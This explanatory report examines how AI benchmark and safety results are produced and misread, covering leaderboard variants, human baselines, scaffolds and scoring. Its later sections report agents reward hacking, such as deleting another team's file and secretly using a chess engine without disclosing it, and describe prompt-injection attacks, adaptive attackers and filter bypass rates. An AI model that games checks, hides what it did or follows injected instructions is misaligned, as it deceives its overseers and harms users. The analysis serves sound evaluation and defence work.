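Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was noise. This is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. The margins were about 20 points in each direction. If these are the usual 95% margins, the highest score among 27 identical copies would average about 20 points above their true strength. Arena estimates this gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

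Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in simulations but reported them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena argues in *Feedback on Figure 7* that such numbers depend entirely on how much spread the simulation assumes. Arena also says the simulation mixes two effects, choosing a variant with a lucky score and choosing one that is actually better. It considers choosing a better variant harmless, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

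That defence works only if the developer then releases the variant it chose. Meta did not, and more votes for the tuned version would not have corrected the mistake. A variant can also win more votes without being better at much else. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of leaderboard data. Win rates on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and does not represent its own human voting.

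Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several private variants, but Arena marks a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. A developer that wants a listing before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

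### Borrowed scores for rival models

Developers usually present a new model's scores in a table beside those of its rivals. The numbers often come from several experiments, even though the table looks like the result of one.

Chan gives two examples from 2024. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3 Opus showed it ahead of GPT-4 in knowledge, science, coding and mathematics, but the GPT-4 scores came from OpenAI's original announcement a year earlier. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. OpenAI then announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason in steps, but the rivals' scores came from tests without such prompting. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 percentage points to 0.4.

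Some companies still compare their new models with competitors' using scores they did not measure themselves. In one week around the start of September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, Google Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic Fable 5.1. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the launch scores were 75.4% for Muse Spark, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini and 67.4% for Fable. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced the numbers in the companies' tables and found that they did not come from one controlled experiment. Google and Meta stated that they had taken their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's table contains whole runs of figures that also appear in Anthropic's, and Marie considers this strong evidence of copying.

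Marie also found that companies reported very different scores for the same model on nominally the same test. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its earlier model Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but anyone who compared Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol would conclude that the OpenAI model was far better. Marie suspects that the two companies used different benchmark revisions, scaffolds, tools, budgets or scoring.

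He objects to comparisons in which the models get unequal effort. The new model may get the latest scaffold, extensive tuning and the highest reasoning setting, while its rivals are represented by older or lower-effort results. That inflates the new model's lead even if every number in the table is accurate. He doesn't object to borrowing scores as such. If the conditions really match, a published score can be better than a new run by someone who doesn't know how to set up the rival's model.

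### Experts without their usual tools

Comparisons with people raise similar problems. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the interactive test behind this claim, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers, and another judges the diagnosis.

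Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3 model to play a panel of five doctors with different roles, diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. The 21 physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9%, but they were not allowed to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information.

The ban was reasonable because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that doctors in practice can look things up, consult colleagues and read care guidelines. All 21 participants were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who might refer such patients to specialists. The study included no physicians with their normal resources and no specialists, so we can't tell from it how much of the 60-point gap would remain against either group.

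The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the main results for the AI systems cover all 304. This difference worked against the AI system, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain the gap, since the journal published most of the 56 after the models' training data ended.

The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that the system far outperformed generalists working alone and without references on rare, difficult cases. It doesn't establish how the system would perform in ordinary practice, where many patients have minor illnesses or none. Like the tests in which all the code contained a flaw, this test could not measure false alarms, because it included no healthy patients.

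### Which people count as the average?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The claim is a clear example of how the choice of comparison group can change a result.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out where the percentile came from. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI had not documented its calculation. GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400. A chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, which roughly matches OpenAI's figure. But most people who sit the February exam have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Repeaters score much lower, so the same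 score earns a higher percentile in February than in July.

Martínez then compared the same score with other groups:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th | Not given |
| July candidates in Illinois | About 68th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Those who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

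The estimates for first-time candidates and for those who passed assume that scores follow a normal distribution. The article also gives the last overall figure as 45th. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the graders marked its essays, so the essay percentiles could be wrong for another reason.

GPT-4's percentile is accurate as a comparison with February candidates, but a reader who wants to know how it compared with practising lawyers needs a comparison with the candidates who passed. Against that group, GPT-4 was about average overall and weak on the essays. Even this comparison may overstate the model's ability. Martínez notes that people sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 had trained on a huge body of text and in effect took it open-book.

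### What a fair baseline requires

The right baseline depends on the claim. To claim that a model beats its rivals, a tester should run the rivals' current versions on the same questions, with the same scoring rule and token budget, and put similar effort into getting the best from each model. If that is too expensive, the tester can use an existing score, but should give its source, date and settings and check that it comes from the same revision of the benchmark. If the settings can't be matched, the tester should mark the score in the table as not comparable.

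For a human baseline, the tester should recruit the people the claim is about. To support a claim that a model is "better than doctors", the tester needs the kind of doctors who would treat the patients in the test cases, working with the references and colleagues they normally rely on. Withholding those resources is reasonable if the claim is explicitly about unaided knowledge. To keep participants from finding the answers online, the tester can use unpublished cases and still let them search. The number of participants and the spread of their scores also matter. In Microsoft's study, the best physician scored 41%, about twice the average.

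Reports of AI failure need a human baseline as much as reports of success do. A model that correctly diagnoses 30% of a set of cases sounds useless until the reader learns that physicians diagnosed 20%. If a hospital plans to give the system to its doctors, it needs a study that compares doctors who have the system with doctors who don't, rather than one that compares doctors with the system itself.

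## Choosing the questions, the answer format and the scoring rule

After choosing a model, a tester has to decide what to ask it, what form the answers should take, and how to mark them. Readers usually see only one percentage, labelled with a quality such as "safety" or "reasoning".

### What a question set covers

A result applies to the questions in the test and to whatever those questions fairly represent. If a developer tests refusals only in English, the result is weak evidence about the same requests in Bengali. If every test is a single message, the result doesn't show what the model will do twenty messages into a conversation. Testers also favour questions that a program can mark, which leaves out work that only an expert can judge, such as a legal memo. They often run only part of a benchmark to save money. A random sample of the questions gives a less precise estimate of the full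 benchmark score, but a hand-picked sample may measure something else.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to check whether they measure the qualities they name. The experts found recurring problems with definitions, tasks and scoring that undermine the claims researchers base on the results. About 27% of the benchmarks used material chosen for convenience. The paper gives the example of a mathematics benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator exam. Such exams use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, and adding more questions from the same exam wouldn't fix this.

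### Four safety tests and what was in them

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measures how far such choices can move a safety score. David Gringras, who also co-wrote the *Frontier Lag* audit, tested six models as they stood in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. He used four benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the unbiased reply is then "unknown".
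- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test describes a user with strong views, then asks for the model's opinion. The model passes if it doesn't simply agree.
- A refusal test, drawn from the benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench, mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse.

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras publicly registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, so he could not quietly choose the analysis that gave the most striking result. He later added one model and one benchmark, and he lists these and other departures from the plan.

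The added benchmark was the sycophancy test. Gringras had first registered a different set of 500 questions under that name, then realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. He kept them as a control. A reader who saw only the label and the score could not have caught the mistake.

The mix of questions matters even when the label is right. The refusal test has 375 requests that the model should answer and 125 that it should refuse. A model that answered every request, even the harmful ones, would score 75%, slightly above the 74.5% that the six models averaged when they answered directly.

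Results on BBQ can depend heavily on which part of the benchmark a tester runs. One of the scaffolds adds a critic, a second copy of the model that checks the first answer for bias and other faults. The critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on passages that didn't contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that did. A tester who had used only the passages without the answer would have reported that the critic slightly improves accuracy.

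### Multiple choice against open answers

Three of Gringras's four benchmarks are multiple-choice, as are most popular safety benchmarks, but people usually ask chatbots open questions. Gringras therefore ran a smaller experiment in which five of the models answered 220 questions in both formats. For comparison, he included the factual questions about AI and some from MMLU, the test of academic subjects.

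| Test | What a higher score means | Multiple choice | Open answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Less agreement with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | More truthful answers | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Less bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | More correct answers | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | More correct answers | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

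Open answers raised all three safety scores, by about 5 to 20 points, and lowered the MMLU score by 9, so no standard amount can be added or subtracted to correct a multiple-choice result. The score for facts about AI changed little, but it comes from only ten questions, too few to rule out an effect of format. The margin of error for that change runs from −16 to +15 points.

The change also varied by model. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 rose by 2.9 points, from 57.1% to 60.0%, while Opus 4.6 rose by 32.9, from 42.1% to 75.0%. GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models in one format and Opus 4.6 in the other. On BBQ, most of the difference between models disappeared without the answer options.

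The experiment can't establish that models behave more safely when they answer freely, because Gringras had to change the scoring along with the answer format. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter and comparing it with a key, while another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open answers using separate instructions for each benchmark. If that judge was lenient, the safety scores would rise with no change in behaviour. Another AI model audited 30 open BBQ answers and found no leniency, but Gringras acknowledges that blind re-scoring by people would be a stronger check.

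Removing the options can also change or break a question. The multiple-choice sycophancy test includes the agreeable answer among the options, while the open version requires the model to write its own answer. Three of the 50 MMLU questions referred to options that the open version no longer included. Without those three, the gap for directly answered questions shrinks from 8.8 points to 6.0. Each figure in the table is the difference between two whole measuring procedures, each with its own questions, format and scorer.

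Smaller changes in wording matter too. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work on sycophancy by the UK AI Security Institute, which found a gap of 24 percentage points, on its own grading scale, between prompts phrased as questions and those phrased in other ways. Gringras cites a medical test, IatroBench, in which five models gave less information about a case when a patient asked than when a doctor did. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that gaps like these weaken claims about how *often* a model behaves in some way, but not claims that it *can*. To say how often a chatbot flatters its users, a tester needs a mix of phrasings like the one those users type.

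### A scaffold that lost the answer options

A scaffold can change the format of a question without the tester noticing. In Gringras's main study, two of the three scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. One let the model reason in steps with a few simple tools, and the other added the critic. The third, called map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, or one more unsafe answer for about every 14 questions.

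In map-reduce, the model breaks a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and then combines the results. The final call includes the original question and its answer options, but each call in between includes only its own sub-question. Gringras traced 150 of these runs and found option markers such as "(A)" in half of the original questions but almost none of the sub-questions. The model was answering something close to an open question and then fitting the result to a list of options.

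To measure how much of the drop came from the missing options, Gringras put them back into every sub-question for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The missing options therefore account for much of the drop in some models and none of it in Llama 4, but this is approximate because the restored version also included an instruction to consider the options.

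On the sycophancy test, the average effect of map-reduce is almost useless because it combines large changes in opposite directions. The average rose by only 0.4 points compared with direct answers, but the share of answers in which the model resisted the user's view fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 (from 49.0% to 32.2%) and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4 (from 11.0% to 29.8%). A company that used the average to predict the effect on its own product could get even the direction wrong.

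Averages across benchmarks have the same weakness. Map-reduce raised the score on the refusal test by 8.4 points because the models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2's wrongful refusals, for example, fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. Gringras estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would generalise. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88. He concludes that nobody should use such a score to decide whether to release a model.

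### How the scorer can make a finding

The refusal test has no answer key, so a person or program must judge whether each reply is a refusal. Gringras's registered plan specified an AI judge, but in an earlier version of the paper he used a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. He later used the AI judge, as planned. The two scorers agreed poorly on the same 11,622 answers, at 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

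Gringras then compared five exploratory findings under both scorers. Only the fall in wrongful refusals under map-reduce was similar under both, at 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge. With the judge, a 14.2-point fall for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a 3.6-point rise, a 28.6-point drop in another measure disappeared, and the rate of information leaking between calls fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. The fifth finding needed qualifying. The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five findings, partly because it misclassified long passages of reasoning as partial compliance.

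An AI judge also makes mistakes. Opus 4.6 checked a sample of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94.7% of them. But when GPT-5.2 re-scored about 50 answers from the refusal test, its agreement with the original scores was only 0.49 on the same 0-to-1 scale, compared with over 0.9 on BBQ and TruthfulQA. Refusals are harder to mark because a reply can decline one part of a request and help with another, and the scoring rule has to count the whole reply as either a refusal or not.

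Even multiple-choice scoring needs a rule for unreadable answers. Gringras counted them as unsafe, which is reasonable for a company whose product would fail in such cases but can mislead a reader who wants to know about the model's judgment. Across the three multiple-choice benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but by 10.7 if they are left out. Leaving them out also changes Gemini 3 Pro's result with the step-by-step scaffold from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.6.

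### How far to trust these numbers

Gringras built his testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested, so small choices about prompts or answer extraction could have unintentionally favored Opus. He used the same prompts and scoring code for all the models and repeated the analysis without Opus. The drop under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 points to 5.6 but was still far larger than chance could explain. The small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant. He asks for an independent replication with software built using a different model.

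The scaffolds were also simple, without the search and memory of commercial products, and a configuration error limited each output to 1,024 tokens. Newer models may react differently. The study didn't test scheming, hacking or knowledge of weapons, so it is unknown whether format affects those results as much. Despite these limits, a tester who quotes a safety score without its format would need evidence that the format made no difference.

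### What a cheating rate over 25 scenarios means

A fixed list of scenarios raises the same problems, as a recent set of results shows. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to pass a task's checks without doing the task properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

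*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates for 20 models, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, the tester asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was using.

Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios", but that is impossible, because a single scenario out of 25 is already 4%. The correct unit is runs, and the average can hide very different patterns. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24:

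(20% + 24 × 0%) ÷ 25 = 0.8%

It would get the same score by cheating in 0.8% of runs on every scenario. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, about what a model would score if it always cheated on one scenario and almost never on the rest. A customer whose work resembles that scenario would have a serious problem. Gray Swan publishes results for each testing environment, so readers can look for such patterns.

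The rates are good evidence for comparing models whose rates are far apart, since all the models faced the same list. They are weaker evidence when the rates are close, because of the margin of error, which for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates don't estimate how often an agent will cheat when working for a customer, because that depends on how often the customer's tasks offer a chance to cheat, and what kind of chance.

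A list of test tasks can also leave out a condition that drastically changes behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. A low cheating rate on solo tasks would therefore be accurate but would not predict how the same model behaves in a team.

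The wording of a single item can have an equally large effect. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that he was testing its ability to play chess and left a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a sentence defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. The model may not have understood the original rule, or it may exploit any rule that leaves room for doubt. Either way, a tester could have reported a benchmark rate of 100% or 0%, depending on which wording they chose.

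Testers also define cheating differently. Gray Swan's definition includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. UK AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute finds such actions with an automated monitor, which can miss some, so it calls its figures lower bounds. A reader therefore can't compare UK AISI's rates with Gray Swan's and conclude that a model has improved. NIST appropriately describes its own cheating figures as detections by its current analysis tool, not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

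Human reviewers and AI judges both miss cheating or see it where there is none. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants opportunities to cheat in a set of coding tasks, so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This should make the count more reliable, but the resulting rate covers only the planted opportunities, so a model that cheats in some other way could still look honest.

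### Checks a reader can run

To judge a result, a reader should first ask for sample questions with the model's answers and scores. Gringras found two errors in his own software by reading answers beside their scores. One had created a false 48-point gap on the factual questions, and the other had made a score appear to be 0%. Ten or twenty examples are often enough to show that a question doesn't test what it is labeled as testing or that the scorer misreads a common type of answer. Testers such as Gray Swan keep their questions private to keep them out of training data, but they can still release a few retired questions and the scoring instructions.

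It also matters which questions or answers the tester left out, and why. Gringras excluded 2,696 of his 62,808 answers and explains each group. The largest group is all 2,000 of Gemini's answers to the sycophancy test, which had come from an older Gemini model by mistake. Excluding them was right, but it affects how to read his results. Gemini has the highest average safety score for direct answers, 89.6%, against 85.2% for Opus 4.6, but its average omits the sycophancy test, on which every other model did badly. Without that test, Opus's average rises to about 94%, which is higher than Gemini's.

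Finally, a reader can ask for the result in a second format, or run that test themselves. Gringras wants developers to report every safety benchmark in both multiple-choice and open form, and calls scores in one format alone uninterpretable. That goes too far, since a multiple-choice score still supports a claim about multiple-choice answers. But the open version is the more relevant test for a claim about a chatbot that people will question freely. Rewriting even 50 of the questions in open form would give a rough idea of how much the scores differ between formats. Whoever does this should check that the rewritten questions still make sense without the options, and have people mark some of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

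## Deciding how hard the attacker tries when testing safeguards

The result of a safeguard test depends on the attacker as well as the model. The tester decides how many attempts the attacker gets, where the agent works, which protections are on, and whether the attacker can learn from failed attempts. Prompt injection is a good case for studying these choices because some developers publish separate results for them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. If the attack succeeds, the agent follows them as though they came from its user, and might send the attacker the user's private messages.

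### One attempt, ten attempts and a hundred

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan built a benchmark from competition attacks that had worked on several models, then measured how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%.

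If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The same formula applies to repeated attempts at ordinary tasks. With p = 4.7%, it gives 38% for ten attempts, a little above the real figure, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The first attempts succeed in the easy scenarios, and most later attempts fail because the remaining scenarios are hard. Repeating similar attacks would have the same effect, because they tend to fail together.

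A simple invented mixture reproduces the results almost exactly. Suppose no attack ever works in 37% of the scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the rest:

| Attempts | Measured | Same 4.7% chance everywhere | 37% of scenarios immune, 7.5% chance in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

Other mixtures would fit as well. For example, attacks on the "immune" scenarios might succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and so would rarely succeed in a test of 100 attempts. An attacker who can automate the work could therefore exceed 63%.

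Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an extreme case of uneven difficulty across scenarios. In a test where the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800, all in the same scenario. Its success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

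A tester has to report two measures, because neither can be calculated from the other. The share of attempts that succeed is the better guide to an attacker who gets only one chance. For a persistent attacker, it is better to use the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each has the same independent chance of success, so it overestimates what repetition achieves when scenarios differ in difficulty. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

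### Where the agent works

In Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker's success seems to depend heavily on the setting. When the agent was writing code, Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, failed in all 200 attempts at each scenario. When the agent used a graphical interface with its reasoning mode on, Shade succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts, and by the 200th attempt had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced that 78.6% to 57.1%.

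The attacker changed along with the setting, although VentureBeat described the 0% and 78.6% results as the same attack in two settings. Opus 4.5 had scored 0% on the graphical interface test with its reasoning mode on, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of Shade, the attacker. Against the original version, Opus 4.6 also scored 0% in the graphical interface. Much of the difference between 0% and 78.6% therefore comes from the stronger attacker, and a reader can't tell how much comes from the setting.

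The effect of the safeguards is also uncertain. The percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later reports. With so few scenarios, a difference of three could easily be chance. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, appeared to do slightly worse with safeguards. The single-attempt rate, which fell from 17.8% to 9.7% for Opus 4.6, is better evidence that the safeguards helped.

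By September, coding agents looked more vulnerable than graphical ones, the reverse of what a buyer might have concluded in February. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 includes new tests of Opus 5 with a stronger attacker for coding, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, compared with 0.18% for the attacker in the graphical interface.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark compares several settings somewhat more fairly. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases in graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and none when the agent used other tools. The setting clearly matters, but these figures apply only to the attacks in the benchmark.

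### What zero successes can support

Anthropic reported in July that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder covered the result under a much broader headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although its article explains that the result depends on auto mode. Auto mode adds one filter that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. With both filters off, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

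Even with auto mode on, zero successes do not establish a rate of zero. If attacks would succeed in a share q of all such scenarios, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent scenarios is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

For 129 scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%, or one scenario in 43. Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, so it would be wrong to use the 1,290 attempts as n and report a bound of 0.23%. A tester would need about 300 scenarios without a success to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

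A bound of 2.3% still allows considerable harm. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls even a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk" and states that no browser agent is immune. An attacker who finds one email that works can send it to thousands of people whose agents will read it.

The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of those the agent will meet. Anthropic instead selected scenarios so that the agent always saw the attack. This makes the test harder in one respect, but it also means the 2.3% applies to scenarios like those tested, not to browsing in general.

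Most importantly, the upper bound applies only to the attacker tested and no longer holds when attackers change their methods. The original attacker had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 in the graphical interface across 14 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 20%. The stronger version of Shade succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios.

A careful version of the claim about Opus 5 would read:

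> In Anthropic's July 2026 test, no attack hijacked Claude Opus 5 in 129 selected browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each and auto mode on. The result is compatible with success in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios against similar attacks. *It sets no limit on what new kinds of attack could achieve.*

The September report also reports no successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios with auto mode on, which puts an upper bound of 2.7% on the success rate. Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test measures how well they carry over to Fable 5.1, not what the same people would have found by attacking Fable 5.1 directly.

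### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to run a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker instead watches how the target responds and revises the attack. Defences that look strong against a fixed list often do much worse against adaptive attackers.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences, using the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that had looked best against fixed attacks.

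The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but to save money they ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they picked from the vulnerable cases. Some of the increase may therefore come from easier targets. They also propose a defence that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. Using these attacks is a better test than using a fixed list, but a seventh method might still defeat the defence.

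Google DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion about its Gemini models a year earlier. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well against a fixed set of attacks. They argue that nobody can list every possible attack, so training a model against known ones can't establish that it is robust.

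Anthropic's reports show the same pattern in much larger models. In each row below, the model is the same, its reasoning mode is on and the additional safeguards are off:

| Model and setting | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, graphical interface | 0% of attempts, 0% of scenarios | 28.0% of attempts, 78.6% of scenarios |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 0.29% of attempts, 2.06% of scenarios | 45.81% of attempts, 80.41% of scenarios |
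| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios |

The stronger attackers in the browser row were human professionals, whom Anthropic hired after its automated test had stopped finding many weaknesses in Opus 4.6, according to its report on Claude Mythos Preview. They also worked in more complex environments, so the attacker is not the only difference between the two tests. With safeguards on, their attacks succeeded in 7.43% of the environments.

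In the coding row, Gray Swan had trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Adding a filter that scans incoming material cut Shade's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. A company that reported only one of these results could claim either that the filter stopped four-fifths of attacks or that it achieved nothing, depending on which result it chose.

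Anthropic argues against reading the 91% attack success rate as a forecast. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. These differences are a good reason not to expect 91% of real attacks to succeed, but a weaker reason to dismiss the result, because anyone can buy access to a widely used coding agent and practise on their own copy before attacking someone else's.

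The coding test may be too easy on new models because Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the latest ones. The attacker therefore adapts to the scenarios but not to the model under test. The professionals' browser attacks had the same problem. They were found against Opus 4.6, and when Anthropic tried them on Mythos Preview, they worked in only one of 148 environments. Anthropic warned that these attacks might miss weaknesses specific to the new model. VentureBeat reports that in a later browser test with 129 environments, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in 5.9% of attempts.

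Even a fixed list of attacks gives different results when its owner updates it. In July, the chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's newer benchmark was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. After Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks, the figures in the September report were 0.4% and 4.8%. Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% and 1.0% on the updated list, so the fair comparison for its 1.0% is the 4.8% for Opus 5 rather than the earlier 2.0%.

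### Which model did the attacker reach?

The September tests also included a safeguard that sometimes made prompt injection easier. When Anthropic's filters flag a request that may involve hacking or biological weapons, they can pass it to an older model. In the coding test with the original version of Shade, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 4.8, the older model, had answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

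Both results are useful, but they support different claims. The 9.26% is the rate for the system customers would use, but without the filter for hidden instructions. The zero is the rate for the newer model, but only on requests that the hacking filter let through, which may have been easier to resist. Passing requests to an older model probably also explains why Opus 5's rate against the original attacker rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. The July test didn't do this, while in September Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests.

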